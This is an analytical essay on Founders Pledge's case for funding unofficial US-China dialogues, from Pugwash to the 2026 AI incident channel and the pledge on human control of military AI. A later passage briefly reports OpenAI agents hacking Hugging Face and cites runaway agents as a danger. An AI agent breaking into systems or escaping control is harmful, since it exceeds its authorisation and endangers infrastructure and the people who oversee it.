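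Ruhl's historical example is the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. Henry Kissinger attended several in the 1960s. Through Pugwash he was invited to Prague, where a Czech contact told him in 1967 that Moscow feared an American rapprochement with China. Two years later, as Nixon's national security adviser, he could pursue that rapprochement. Ruhl doubts that Pugwash was decisive, since Kissinger already knew plenty about the balance of power and any adviser might have seen the opportunity.

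Unofficial contacts may matter sooner in a crisis. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) also describes such talks as a way to keep a channel open when officials are not speaking. Participants can pass on information at a meeting or call someone they met at an earlier one.

Ruhl's best example is the 2020 war scare, when parts of the Chinese military apparently believed the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea as an "October surprise" before its election. A former policymaker who worked at the Pentagon at the time told him that Chinese officials were so worried that they sent signals through Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The signals reached the Pentagon's leaders, who used the Defense Telephone Link to reassure Beijing. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, "If we're going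 to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

If this account is right, the dialogues gave the Pentagon a reason to use an existing hotline. Beijing may also find it easier to raise a fear through scholars, whom it can disown, than to admit it on an official line. But the account depends on one unnamed person. Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that intelligence about Chinese fears had prompted his call. Both explanations could be true, and the intelligence may have included reports from the dialogues. If it came from elsewhere, the dialogues only confirmed what the Pentagon already knew, and Milley would probably have called anyway.

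Ruhl also imagines a crisis in which one state's intelligence agencies notice that a rival has gathered huge computing resources and seems about to train a transformative AI system. Dialogue participants contact eminent scientists in the rival state to ask whether this is true. If the scientists think the training run may be unsafe, the first state can raise the alarm internationally and press for a delay.

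This is much harder than passing on a fear that Beijing wants Washington to hear. The scientists would be confirming a secret project to a foreign power and could be imprisoned for it, and a public alarm based on their answers would make others afraid to reply next time. Asking them to confirm it also fits poorly with Ruhl's statement elsewhere in the report that Founders Pledge does not want to help transfer non-public information. A scientist could more safely explain what kinds of training run are dangerous, without saying whether the government is planning one.

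### Why a closed state might be easier to persuade

Ruhl considers raising an issue's salience, or getting officials to treat it as important, the strongest route. Diplomats focus on urgent matters and may not know enough about AI to see a danger several years away. A dialogue can alert well-connected people in two or more countries to that danger at once. Because there are few intermediaries between these people and decision-makers, the idea is less likely to get garbled. Participants can also issue joint statements, which may ease the fear that one side is trying to trick the other into slowing down. Embarrassment can help too, since experts who arrive with nothing while their counterparts bring long research reports may start some research of their own.

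Ruhl prefers salience but does not rank the seven routes, because he expects their importance to vary by country and subject. His preference makes most sense for a donor. An American foundation that wants its government to worry about AI accidents can pay for research, roundtables and op-eds. In China, the law may forbid similar grants, officials may suspect an influence operation, and the donor may not know whom to fund. A dialogue is one of the few ways left to reach the Chinese policy debate.

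Ruhl came to think that outsiders can have more influence on a one-party state than he had assumed after reading *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book on how foreign scientists influenced Soviet policy. Evangelista finds that the Soviet system's centralisation, which in theory should have kept foreign ideas out, sometimes helped them once they were in. If the general secretary accepted an argument, its supporters could defeat strong opposition from the military and the arms industry. Fewer people also competed for the leader's attention than in Washington.

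Ruhl sees a similar structure in China, which modelled its party-state on the Soviet one and has concentrated more power under Xi Jinping. He warns that the two countries differ in countless ways, and calls the relevance of the Soviet case a major uncertainty. The warning deserves a lot of weight because centralisation magnifies the leader's existing views. In a review of writing on Pugwash that Founders Pledge quotes, the historian Paul Rubinson describes Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev as especially open to the views of these scientists. Under a leader who distrusts foreign experts, the same structure would shut them out more completely than a divided government could.

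This kind of influence also requires someone who can reach the leader. Amanda Kerrigan, Lydia Grek and Michael Mazarr advised in a 2023 RAND report that organisers of US-China dialogues might have to work out who is influential on each subject in China and what it would take to bring them to a meeting. Their advice suggests that organisers do not already know whom to invite.

### What Pugwash and the research show

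Ruhl's leading example of a dialogue that solved a problem comes from the negotiations over the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The two sides needed to tell secret underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. The Soviet Union objected to human inspectors, so scientists at Pugwash proposed monitoring with "black boxes", or sealed seismic detectors, instead. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, both credited Pugwash with helping.

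The treaty never used the black boxes. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, so the problem the detectors were meant to solve remained. Ruhl says the proposal still helped move deadlocked talks forward. Seaborg's testimony supports this, and he was not a Pugwash scientist, whereas Wiesner was writing to support Pugwash's nomination for the Nobel Peace Prize. Seaborg valued the sign that Moscow was "loosening" its demands, so the episode is better evidence for information exchange than for technical problem solving.

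Pugwash may have had more influence on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. American scientists had concluded that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more warheads to get through them, and would make a crisis more dangerous by rewarding whoever struck first. They spent years making this case to Soviet scientists, at Pugwash and in smaller meetings that grew out of it, and at least one important sceptic changed his mind. Evangelista argues that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders. Rani Martin, who examined the case while a student at Oxford, thinks the discussions, "if they had any effect", were necessary for Moscow to propose extensive limits.

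That condition is hard to remove. Few records survive of the advice Soviet leaders received. They would also have heard the same argument from American officials, and they may have been willing to give up missile defences because their own worked badly. The dialogue carried an existing American argument to people who could repeat it in Moscow, which is how Ruhl's salience route is supposed to work.

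The other successes Ruhl cites raise similar doubts. The psychologist Herbert Kelman ran private workshops for Israelis and Palestinians for two decades, and some participants later became official negotiators, but many other things led to the Oslo Accords. Ruhl also lists unofficial US-Iran talks that preceded the 2015 nuclear deal, but officials from both countries were also holding secret Track I talks in Oman before the deal. Ruhl acknowledges that self-promotion makes such claims hard to judge.

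The statistical evidence is inconclusive. In *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, Böhmelt (2010) compared official and unofficial mediation across many conflicts. Official mediation tended to work better, because governments have more leverage and resources, but combining the two could work better still. Ruhl reports that the combination outperformed official mediation by a factor of 1.2, but in a note he quotes Böhmelt as putting the advantage at about 20 percentage points. If official mediation succeeded 40% of the time, the combination would succeed 48% of the time by the first measure and 60% by the second.

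Ruhl treats the result as weak evidence whichever figure is right. Böhmelt corrects for mediated conflicts not being a random sample, but disputes that attract both kinds of mediator may still be easier to resolve than those that attract only one. The study also concerns outside mediators, whereas a US-China dialogue usually has none. Much other research is even less comparable to the US-China case. For example, *Scoping Study Multitrack Diplomacy* (2018), from GPPAC, a network of peacebuilding organisations, reviews work on conflicts within states.

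Many organisers appeal to contact theory, which holds that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice. A 2006 meta-analysis found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice, so contact accounts for less than 5% of the variation. Ruhl accepts that the effect is probably real but does not rely on it, because many of the experiments involved students, states may have real conflicts of interest, and nobody knows how friendlier attitudes among delegates lead to friendlier relations between countries. This is sensible, but it means his claims about trust rest largely on interviews with organisers and participants, who have reason to think their meetings matter.

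Some of the most useful doubts come from people who work on these dialogues. David Santoro of Pacific Forum, which runs unofficial US-China nuclear talks, recalled that early Chinese contributions were mostly "pre-cooked talking points" and that for a long time both sides explained their positions without trying to bring them closer. He thinks Track II should work towards official talks, not replace them. In their RAND report, Kerrigan, Grek and Mazarr warned that a dialogue without links to policymakers becomes an "academic pursuit". In Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, Ruhl and Stephen Clare call tractability the biggest concern, because states have strong incentives to compete. A dialogue can correct a false belief about a rival's plans, but if the rival does intend to gain a military advantage, better information will confirm that it does.

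### Spies, false claims and official talks

One of Ruhl's interviewees said some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Ruhl wants organisers to warn participants that anything they say may reach the other government, and to rule out subjects that could give away dangerous capabilities. Within those limits, he thinks spies may be useful because they carry a reassuring message straight to officials. An American participant in one dialogue told DefenseScoop much the same.

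False information is more dangerous, since a delegate who exaggerates a military's capabilities could speed up the race that the dialogue is supposed to slow. Ruhl advises organisers to demand evidence, debrief participants, and tell officials which claims are uncorroborated. He also suggests comparing claims made in different dialogues, although he found that coordination between them was ad hoc and very limited. Comparison works only if the sources are independent, and five Chinese delegations that repeat the same claim may all have received the same instructions.

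Governments can also use dialogues to run influence campaigns. The KGB and the East German Stasi funded Western peace groups and placed agents in them, and one Reagan administration official called people at Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Ruhl proposes investigating who funds a dialogue and briefing participants before and after each meeting. He recognizes that Beijing could be just as suspicious of an American donor who wants to change Chinese priorities, so he prefers money from neutral countries or from several funders together. He would also have participants ask what the other side thinks of a problem instead of telling it what to do.

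Finally, a badly run dialogue can interfere with official diplomacy, for instance if a government mistakes an expert's idea for an offer. Ruhl's remedy is to keep governments informed, which is straightforward when they support the talks. But in his example the administration is hostile, so organisers would be reporting to people who might prefer to stop them. Secrecy would still be worse, because it would make the dialogue look like the unauthorised diplomacy that the Logan Act forbids.

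### What a donor should look for

Ruhl argues that a donor worried about catastrophe should fund dialogues on nuclear war, biosecurity or dangerous technology. He rejects the claim, which he occasionally heard, that it matters more that rivals meet than what they discuss. The donor should then ask whether the organisers have the convening power to attract people whom governments listen to, ideally from both American parties. Participants' rank also matters. A scholar interviewed for the RAND report said that Chinese participants never accept a counterpart junior to themselves. The organisers also need a plan for getting ideas from the dialogue to policymakers, such as private briefings or trips to Washington. Ruhl does not recommend funding a dialogue with no connection to policymaking.

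A donor who applied this last test too strictly would stop funding the dialogue just when it became useful as a hedge against political change, because an administration that rejects cooperation will not want to hear what the dialogue has produced. It would fit Ruhl's argument better to let contact with Congress, career officials and people likely to serve in the next administration count toward the test.

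In Founders Pledge's experience, one session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, including a week of hotel and conference rooms and briefings before and after. Ruhl defends business-class flights, good dinners and, where culturally appropriate, subsidised alcohol, because senior people expect some comfort and his interviewees said that the most candid conversations happen at the bar. He thinks the price compares well with that of research projects and op-eds aimed at the same officials, but he has no measure of how often dialogues, research or op-eds change a decision. Building trust also takes repeated meetings with the same people, and two sessions a year through a hostile four-year presidency would cost between $800,000 and $2.4 million.

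## What was funded and what governments agreed, 2023–2026

Ruhl and Founders Pledge began with sums that would each pay for about one dialogue session. They gave $200,000 to Pacific Forum's US-China talks on nuclear weapons and $100,000 to a dialogue on AI between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They also gave €115,000 to talks on AI and biology between INHR, a nonprofit that convenes experts, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), and $100,000 to Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment.

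The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund makes its own grants, but Founders Pledge members also give on the researchers' advice, and the researchers sometimes recommend an organisation without knowing whether anyone will give. A sum listed beside an organisation's name may therefore not have come from the fund. *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* lists the Pacific Forum, Brookings and INHR dialogues as ones that Founders Pledge "and our members have funded", without separating the two sources. The same list includes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together AI scientists from China and the West.

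A grant from the fund supports the Conclave, a twice-yearly meeting in Washington hosted by the National Academies' arms control committee. It brings together the organisers and funders of unofficial American dialogues with China, Russia and India, along with officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the National Security Council. Founders Pledge came up with the idea after finding that leading Chinese AI experts were being invited to several dialogues on much the same subjects, while other subjects had no dialogues.

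Ruhl had complained that organisers hardly coordinated, and the Conclave directly addresses this. It also gives officials a regular place to hear what dialogue participants have learned. In Ruhl's model, passing these lessons to officials is the step most likely to fail. Organisers must share them without breaking their own meetings' confidentiality rules, so officials will often hear a claim without learning who made it.

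### The grants of 2025

The fund had granted about $1.9 million by the end of 2024. In 2025 it granted another $1.68 million to ten projects, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. About $930,000 of that went to diplomacy. Pacific Forum received $250,000 to start a nuclear dialogue among American, Chinese and Russian experts, and INHR received $200,000 for US-China talks on AI and biosecurity and on advanced AI, including agents that carry out tasks on their own. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which runs the CATALINK hotline project, received $140,000 to plan US-China talks on very advanced AI that would "resonate with the current U.S. administration". Another $50,000 paid for Brookings and the Hoover Institution, a more conservative think tank, to brief administration officials on their US-China AI dialogues. Inter Mediate, which specialises in backchannel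 talks, received $40,000 through a pool of nuclear funders that Founders Pledge had co-founded.

The remaining $250,000 went to CNAS for a dialogue among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The dialogue does not include China and has export controls on its agenda, so it departs from Ruhl's 2022 advice to start with the rivals most likely to fight each other.

The year's largest grant, $400,000, funds research by Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute on how to stop a nuclear war after it has begun. Founders Pledge developed the project with Lewis from Ruhl's work on the subject. The project is consistent with Ruhl's hotline study, which gave research priority over new equipment.

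It is unclear how much of this happened after Ruhl left. His staff page at Open Philanthropy dates his move to June 2025, but the *2025 Impact Report* calls him co-lead of the fund "for 2025 & part of 2026". Both could be correct if he kept a part-time role. Matt Lerner now leads the programme, which still lists CBMs for military AI among the things it funds.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts all philanthropic funding for backchannel diplomacy involving the United States at $1 million to $4 million a year. The fund's own grants show how rough this estimate is. The fund gave $890,000 to such dialogues in 2025, not counting Inter Mediate, whose work does not always involve Americans. That would be 22% of the total at the high end of the range and 89% at the low end.

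The figure supports Ruhl's claim that the field is neglected, but it comes from an organisation asking for donations to fill the gap. In December 2025 the fund held $7.5 million it had not yet granted, more than the high estimate for the whole field's annual funding. It had received three-quarters of its lifetime donations that year. Founders Pledge expected to spend most of that balance within a few quarters, and the fund also pays for work on biosecurity and AI safety. Still, the size of the balance suggests that good organisers and willing Chinese counterparts may have been scarcer than money.

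### Official talks stop and start again

The official U.S.-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 had no second round. The National Security Council and the State Department led the U.S. side and treated AI as a matter of national security, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seemed to see the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks.

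When they met in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi reached one understanding, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a "dead hand" that launches automatically, but it does little about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A president could keep to the understanding and still order a launch because an AI warning system had mistaken a satellite for a missile.

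Ruhl had imagined a president who talks to rivals losing to one with no interest in talking, and the 2024 election came close to that. Someone who urged Trump's transition team to continue the AI talks recalls in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) counts more than two years without an official AI dialogue after Geneva. Unofficial dialogues kept receiving funding during that time, as Ruhl had hoped. He had expected official talks to return with a new president, but the same administration changed its mind after about 16 months.

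Officials said the change came from alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful model Anthropic had just introduced. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two sides quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. After the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At first, Washington issued no similar announcement and Beijing gave no date, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

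The dialogue then began on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during their eighth round of economic and trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under that arrangement, according to CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on formal talks and an emergency line for AI incidents. He named runaway agents and non-state actors as the dangers, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

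### The September agreements and the Shenzhen meeting

Xi came to the White House four days later. In the Chinese account of his talks with Trump, Li and Yan's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and work together against misuse. Trump agreed that they should keep talking. The White House published the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published them the next day in a one-page statement.

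Three agreements between the United States and China bear on Ruhl's argument. The governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI, with a meeting by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", for both. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two sides had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention between their militaries, ABC News reported. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

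On 10 November, Bessent said the coming dialogue in Shenzhen would be used to share AI testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

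Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His descriptions of the promise differ considerably in scope. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that it applied to "any military decisions", that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that a human must be involved before any "major military operation" begins. The first version could rule out drones that choose their own targets, while the last would allow thousands of them once a general had ordered the offensive.

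The Chinese readout, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), is vaguer. Xi called for both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. The two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but the readout contains nothing about military AI, the incident channel or the memorandum. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military promise would work.

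It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. Bessent and He could have held it in Shenzhen, where both were present, but neither the Chinese readout nor AsiaOne's account mentions a separate session or any decision from one, or indicates that the channel is working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The Shenzhen promise came in the same week that Russia and the United States kept the words "prohibitions and restrictions" out of the UN text on autonomous weapons. This supports Ruhl's view that an informal step between two key states is easier than a treaty. The promise was also easier to make because it required so little. Neither side has published a text that the other could accuse it of breaking. Cooperation did not depend on warmer relations. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted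 China's access to advanced AI chips, including through data centres abroad.

### The channel and Ruhl's 2024 proposal

| | Ruhl's proposals, June 2024 | Public terms, September–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A written agreement modelled on those of 1963 and 1971 | Separate statements by the two governments |
| Scope | Civilian and military AI together | An AI incident channel, plus a memorandum on military crises |
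| Incidents | Malfunctions and losses of control, including systems from third countries | "Serious" incidents, with no public threshold |
| Advance notice | Possibly large training runs and new military systems | Shared testing methods, but no public list of notifications |
| Equipment | A new line or existing ones, with text messages and receipts | A new channel, with no technical details |
| Response | Agreed rules for using hotlines | No public rule on who answers or how fast |

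The closest match is in the danger the channel is meant to address. Ruhl's example of an AI system from a third country breaking into critical infrastructure is similar to Bessent's runaway agents.

Ruhl's other example, an American drone swarm that malfunctions in the South China Sea, may not be covered by either arrangement. Bessent and He are economic officials, and the memorandum concerns the armed forces. In the first minutes after an attack on a port's computers, nobody may know whether a military unit, a criminal or a faulty AI agent is responsible. If the warning goes to an economic ministry, someone there has to pass it to the military before the military reacts. Ruhl's single agreement for civilian and military AI would have avoided that problem in principle, though Chinese officials might still have had to pass the message between offices.

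The two governments have so far agreed on the easiest parts of Ruhl's proposal. Sharing test methods reveals much less than announcing a training run, and announcing a channel is easier than making sure someone answers it. The missing rules on staffing and response matter most, because the Defense Telephone Link also began as an agreement to open a channel.

### Did the dialogues help?

Founders Pledge says that dialogues it supported "preceded" the official steps of 2024. That is true, but it would probably be true of almost any official step. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running since 2019, two years before Ruhl joined Founders Pledge, so his recommendation could only have added to it. Better evidence that the dialogues influenced policy would be a participant who remembers taking a proposal to an official, a briefing that an official then used, or a phrase that originated in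 a dialogue and later appeared in a government text.

It is hard to tell from the wording of the nuclear understanding whether unofficial dialogue contributed to it, because Horowitz and Scharre had published a similar idea in 2021. The Biden administration made human control of nuclear launches official policy in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. The US government therefore did not need unofficial dialogue to think of asking. Why China agreed is harder to explain. Chinese experts who had discussed the idea with Americans for years might have made agreement easier, but confirming that would require an account from someone who advised the Chinese leadership.

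The AI model Mythos is a more obvious cause of the 2026 agreements. Unofficial dialogues continued throughout 2025 without restarting official talks, but the governments were talking within weeks of Mythos appearing, and the officials who described this gave the model as the reason. By September, Bessent was also discussing an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, and he held OpenAI's management responsible. Xiao, whose centre at Tsinghua is Brookings's partner, cites the "growing number of incidents involving frontier AI systems" as a reason the long gap in official talks was so remarkable. China's interest in a steadier relationship is another possible cause, since both governments were looking for things to agree on while they extended a trade truce.

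Alarm helps explain why the governments wanted to talk, but it explains less well why they chose an incident channel. The channel's resemblance to Ruhl's article is weak evidence that anyone in either government had read it. Scholars at Tsinghua have also recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents, which is nearly the wording of the September announcement, though the phrase is a plain description of such a channel. The Cold War hotline is a familiar precedent, and one senior American official explained the idea by pointing to similar channels in other areas.

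Some of the commentary on these events also comes from organisations that Founders Pledge funds. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argued as the September summit ended that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. All three write for IST, which had received $140,000 from Founders Pledge the year before to plan US-China talks. CNAS, which urged Trump to raise military AI with Xi, had received $250,000. Both organisations worked on these subjects before the grants and may well be right, but their agreement with Ruhl is not independent support for his case.

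The $50,000 that paid for Brookings and Hoover to brief administration officials is the most promising place to look for influence. The money was meant to reach people in government while the official talks were stopped, and some of those people may have worked on the channel a year later. Founders Pledge reports that the briefings reached a wider range of policymakers, but does not name them or identify a decision that changed. An official's account of using one of the briefings to prepare for the talks with He Lifeng would be much stronger evidence than the fact that the briefings came first.
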